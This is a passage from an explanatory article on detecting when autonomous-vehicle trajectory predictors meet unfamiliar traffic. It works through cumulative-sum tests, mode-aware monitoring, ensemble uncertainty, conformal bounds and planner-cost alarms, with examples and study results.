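Here $\epsilon_t$ is the latest error, $f$ describes how likely each size of error is in normal driving, and $g$ describes the same after a change. At each step, the monitor divides the error's likelihood under $g$ by its likelihood under $f$ and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score, which rises if $g$ explains the error better. If the result is negative, the monitor resets the score to zero. When the score reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

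Suppose errors average 0.5 m in normal driving and 1.5 m after a change, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m and a bell-shaped distribution in both cases. The logarithm then simplifies to

$$\ln\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}=\frac{1.5-0.5}{0.5^2}\left(\epsilon_t-\frac{0.5+1.5}{2}\right)=4\,(\epsilon_t-1)$$

An error of 1.5 m adds 2 to the score, and an error of 0.5 m subtracts 2. With a threshold of 5, a change after the third frame produces an alarm on the sixth:

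| Frame | Error | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 m | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 m | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 m | −2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 m | +2.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5 m | +2.0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.5 m | +2.0 | 6 (alarm) |

The single larger error in frame 2 has no lasting effect. Without the reset to zero, 100 normal frames would lower the score to about −200, and it would then take 100 bad frames to bring it back to zero.

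A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) cites a standard result that a threshold of $|\ln\alpha|$ keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ per frame. A threshold of 5 therefore guarantees an average of at least 148 frames before a false alarm, which is only about 15 seconds at ten frames per second. Guaranteeing an average of an hour would require a threshold of 10.5, which would delay the alarm in the example from the third bad frame to the sixth. The guarantee also assumes that successive errors are independent, but forecasts made a tenth of a second apart cover nearly the same motion, so one misjudged braking manoeuvre can produce a run of large errors.

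Engineers seldom know in advance what errors will look like on an unfamiliar road, so Guo and colleagues also describe a version that assumes the normal distribution of errors shifts upwards by at least a chosen amount. The worked example uses this version with an assumed shift of 1 m. Assuming too large a shift can prevent the alarm. If engineers had assumed a shift of 4 m, only errors above 2.5 m would raise the score, and a steady error of 1.5 m would leave it at zero.

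### Separate scores for the two modes

The two modes make a test that assumes a single normal distribution unreliable. If errors average 1.5 m at every busy junction, the monitor in the example would soon raise an alarm at each one, even though the predictor is performing as it usually does there. A threshold high enough to prevent this would delay alarms on quiet roads.

Guo and Su call their solution Mode-Aware CUSUM. It assigns each new error to the mode more likely to have produced it, then compares the error with what is normal for that mode. Each mode has its own score and threshold, and the threshold adapts to how much recent errors in that mode have varied.

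Guo and Su needed to know exactly when a change began to measure the delay, so they altered recorded tracks from a set moment onwards, using small, physically plausible shifts designed to mislead the predictor. On NGSIM, these shifts raised the ADE by 27% for GRIP++ and 30% for FQA. The table gives results for three levels of knowledge about the errors after the change. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

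| Known about errors after the change | Average delay | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 8.2 steps | 0.034 | 0.95 |
| Mean and variance | 9.1 steps | 0.036 | 0.93 |
| Nothing | 12.4 steps | 0.035 | 0.895 |

nuScenes has two frames per second, so these delays would be about four to six seconds. Guo and Su define the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average number of steps before a false alarm, so a rate of 0.035 would mean a false alarm about every 29 steps, or 14 seconds. Their simulations of switching errors give an average of over 2,000 steps before a false alarm, so the two sets of results must use different thresholds or calculations.

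In those simulations, separate scores helped most when a mode lasted for a while before switching. The average detection delay was then 11.2 steps, compared with 18.7 for a test that used one distribution. When the mode never switched, the delays were almost the same, at 11.8 and 12.3 steps.

The method can also miss failures because it infers the mode from the error itself. If a new road raises errors from the low mode's usual range to the high mode's, the monitor may treat this as an ordinary switch between modes. For example, a predictor's 1.5 m errors at roundabouts would look like its normal errors at a busy junction.

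In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) address part of this problem by monitoring pairs of successive errors, which also reflect how often the errors switch mode. The probability of a switch at each step was 0.15 (about one switch every seven steps) when vehicles followed each other steadily on a highway, about 0.5 at on-ramps and signalised intersections, and 0.87 at roundabouts without signals. A monitor calibrated on highways might therefore detect a roundabout from the switching rate alone, but Guo and Su did not test this. Their experiments again used recorded tracks that they had altered.

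When set to catch 95% of the altered cases, the new monitor also flagged 24% of normal cases on NGSIM and 39% on ApolloScape, while the mode-aware test flagged 36% and 51%. At equal false-alarm levels, the average delay was 17.5 steps for the new monitor and 26.9 for the mode-aware test. The mode-aware test's delay was more than twice its delay in the earlier study, so delays in steps depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

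### Waiting for the predicted moment

A vehicle can calculate a forecast's error only after the predicted moment has passed. A monitor that uses the average error over six seconds must therefore wait six seconds after each forecast. With the four-second delay above, the alarm could come ten seconds after the vehicle reaches an unfamiliar road. A car travelling at 7 m/s takes only nine seconds to drive halfway round a roundabout with a radius of 20 m, so it might leave before the alarm. The wait may be shorter, because forecasts made during the approach can already be wrong.

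A monitor that scored only the first second of each forecast would produce a result sooner, but serious errors would be harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. In the background example, the constant-velocity forecast for the braking car is off by only 1.5 m after one second, so the monitor could classify the start of a serious error as an ordinary one.

### The model's own uncertainty

A network's estimate of its own uncertainty is available as soon as the network makes a forecast. In a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks from different random starting points and compare their forecasts. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which runs several times on the same input with different parts switched off at random. Five forecasts for a car that end within a metre of each other indicate low uncertainty, but if they end 15 m apart, the vehicle should drive cautiously.

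Agreement between the forecasts does not guarantee that they are right, because all the networks learned from the same traffic. Five networks trained on motorways may all forecast that a car approaching a roundabout will keep its speed. Guo and Su (2026) call such failures "silent" because the forecasts look plausible and the reported uncertainty does not rise.

Their experiments give limited support to this claim. In the 2025 study, two likelihood-based methods had AUROC values of 0.78 and 0.48 for GRIP++, compared with 0.93 for Mode-Aware CUSUM. In the 2026 study, every method received only the sequence of past errors, so the test did not measure the network's own uncertainty. The 2025 study compared ensembles and dropout with Mode-Aware CUSUM only on computing time, which was 38.7 milliseconds for ensembles, 29.4 for dropout and 5.1 for Mode-Aware CUSUM. Neither study measured how often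 an ensemble stays confident on an unfamiliar road.

Uncertainty estimates can also need correction on familiar roads. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applied an ensemble and dropout to the highway predictor X-TRACK. The regions meant to contain the true position 95% of the time came close to that rate only after a correction based on held-out data.

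The way a network distributes its attention among other road users can also give an early sign of trouble. Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025), in *TPK*, compared this attention with a simple rule that gives more importance to road users who are close or approaching quickly. Forecast errors tended to be larger when the network departed from the rule, but the correlation was only 0.23 in the best experiment and 0.12 in the final model. Even at 0.23, the departure accounts for about 5% of the variation in error, too little for a reliable alarm by itself.

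### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a list of past errors to calculate a bound for the next one. Engineers take recorded cases that the network did not train on, calculate the error in each, and sort the errors by size. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the rule for choosing the bound. With $n$ past errors and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, it is the $k$-th smallest error, where

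$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 10%, $k$ is 90.

The reasoning assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. With a probability of at least 90%, it is among the 90 smallest and so no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. This holds however bad the predictor is, because a worse predictor has a wider bound.

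*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calculated such bounds for constant-velocity forecasts on nuScenes. The radius grew from about 1 m half a second ahead to about 27 m six seconds ahead. In one example, the car turned when the forecast went straight, but its path stayed within the bounds. However, a circle of that larger radius is about 15 traffic lanes wide, so a planner that had to avoid all of it would often find no clear route.

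A new road type breaks exchangeability. Suppose the 90th smallest of 99 motorway errors is 2 m, which sets the bound, and half of the errors are below 0.5 m. If every error is four times as large at a roundabout, only those that would have been below 0.5 m on the motorway stay within 2 m, so the bound holds in about half the cases instead of 90%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that bounds fail too often when the new cases are harder than the old ones and are wider than necessary when the new cases are easier.

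*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) found the second effect on nuScenes. Bounds calculated from vehicles travelling below 5 m/s held for 99.8% of faster vehicles, although the target was 90%. The paper concludes that a change of speed never makes the bounds fail too often, but it reports only the change from slow to fast traffic. Bounds calculated from the faster traffic, which was easier, would probably fail too often for slow vehicles.

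Forecast errors don't always change much in a new place. In the experiment with constant-velocity forecasts in Boston and Singapore, 90% of errors were below 23.9 m in one city and below 23.7 m in the other. Constant-velocity forecasts aren't learned from data, so their errors depend mainly on how vehicles move. Error bounds calculated from straight driving did need a correction for the shift when applied to turns. With that correction, they held in 90.5% of cases.

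One type of correction gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. This can help with a covariate shift but not with a concept shift, in which drivers respond differently to the same situation. Recalibrating on local traffic can help with both. In the zonotope study, bounds for pedestrians in unfamiliar scenes held in 90.9% of cases on average, but the researchers had calibrated on half of each new scene, and a vehicle that has just arrived has no such data.

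Conformal bounds can also serve as an alarm. In familiar traffic, about 2 of every 20 errors should exceed a 90% bound. If cases are independent, 8 or more would exceed it by chance in only about one of every 2,400 sets of 20. The drawback, as with the cumulative-sum test, is that the vehicle has to wait for the errors.

### Alarms only for errors that affect the plan

Many forecasting errors are harmless. If the predictor expects a car in the next lane to go straight but the car turns away from the self-driving vehicle, the vehicle has more room than it planned for. An error of the same size is dangerous if the car turns into the vehicle's lane instead. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a monitor that responds only to dangerous errors.

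One monitor uses the planner's cost, a number that rises when the situation becomes less safe or the drive less comfortable. The planner calculates this cost for many possible forecasts. As each predicted moment arrives, the monitor calculates the actual cost and ranks it among the predicted costs. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is higher than nearly all of them. It doesn't have to wait for the whole forecast period to end, because it can compare costs at each time step.

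Suppose engineers want alarms only when the actual cost is in the worst 5% of what the predictor considers possible. If they use 59 forecasts and raise an alarm only when the cost is at least as high as the highest of the 59, a false alarm requires all 59 to fall outside the worst 5%. The probability of this is at most

$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$$

The corresponding guarantee for missed errors is nearly useless because the two limits always add up to 100%. But the monitor did much better in practice than these worst-case limits.

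Farid and colleagues tested the monitor on forecasts from Trajectron++ in 260 nuPlan scenarios with simulated driving. They inspected 2,568 forecasts by eye and marked the errors that mattered for the ego vehicle, without looking at the planning costs. The table shows each method at its best setting. The last method raises an alarm when the predictor had assigned a low probability to a road user's actual position.

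| Method | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the actual cost | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision below a limit | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Collision possible if others behave as badly as they can | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Actual position unlikely under the forecast | 45.9% | 24.5% |

An older test based on the planner's cost missed fewer errors (5.8%) but raised more than twice as many false alarms (18.5%).

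Only 3.5% of the forecasts, about 90, contained an error that mattered. The monitor would have detected about 83 of these and raised about 208 false alarms, so roughly five in seven alarms would have been false. A vehicle that braked hard at each alarm would be unpleasant to ride in and could be hit from behind.

Weaknesses in the planner's cost also affect the monitor. One part of the cost is the time to collision, which Farid and colleagues calculated by assuming that other road users keep their speed and direction. If a car ahead is about to brake, the cost may stay low until the car brakes. The monitor would then warn only after the situation had become worse, though there may still be time to react.

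### What a vehicle can do after an alarm

If the vehicle has a driver, it can hand over control, as Guo and colleagues propose for a car entering an unfamiliar intersection. But the driver may not be paying attention, as the Tempe crash showed, and a robotaxi may have no driver. Both studies by Guo and Su leave the vehicle's response to future work.

Slowing down reduces how far ahead in time the vehicle has to forecast. Braking at a moderate 3 m/s², a car takes 4.7 seconds to stop from 14 m/s but only 2.3 seconds from 7 m/s, and forecasts are usually much more accurate over the shorter time. The vehicle can also replan from its latest observations. Farid and colleagues suggest using alarms to decide when to replan, which would save computing power when everything is going as expected.

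A planner can also leave more room around each forecast. *When Environments Shift* (2026) plans around conformal bounds widened to allow for a distribution shift. However, leaving more room may change how others behave, for example by tempting drivers to cut in. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that such reactions alter the data used to calculate the bounds. Its method lets the vehicle drive with the current bounds, recalculates them from the resulting traffic, and repeats both steps until the bounds settle.

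Falling back on traffic rules seems less promising so far. In *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026) used rules to adjust the probabilities of a network's forecasts and trained a second network to switch the rules off where they fitted badly. On Argoverse 2, this reduced the overall errors of three predictors by at most 0.3%. They tested the method on ordinary traffic, so it might help more after an alarm.

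### Evidence from real driving

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, which predates most of these monitors, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) proposed warning a driver before a learned model fails. They split about 150,000 recorded sequences from Swiss roads into thirds. They used one third to train a camera-based driving model to predict the human driver's speed and steering. On another third, they recorded where the model's output differed from the human's by more than a set limit, and trained a second network to predict such failures up to two seconds ahead. They used separate recordings because a model does unusually well on the data it learned from. They tested the second network on the last third and report that it could learn to predict failures.

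This approach warns of an error before it happens, which a monitor based on past errors cannot do. But the warning network learns from examples of failure, so it may be unreliable on types of road missing from the recordings. A human drove the car throughout the test, so the results do not show whether a driver would have taken over in time.

Farid and colleagues also ran their monitor on 3,890 forecasts from nuScenes and nuPlan, using recordings of human driving that contained no collisions. The monitor flagged 5.4% or 6.4% of the forecasts, depending on its setting, while the method based on unlikely positions flagged 58.5%. In one flagged case, Trajectron++ had forecast that a pedestrian near a crossing would stand still, but the pedestrian moved quickly towards the vehicle. This was a constant-state failure in real traffic, though the monitor detected it only in a replay.

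None of these three research groups reports a vehicle acting on a monitor's alarms on public roads, or a test in which a highway-trained predictor is given roundabout traffic. Researchers could run the second test with existing recordings by training a predictor on highD, feeding it highway traffic followed by roundabout traffic from rounD, and measuring how many seconds after the switch the monitor raises an alarm.
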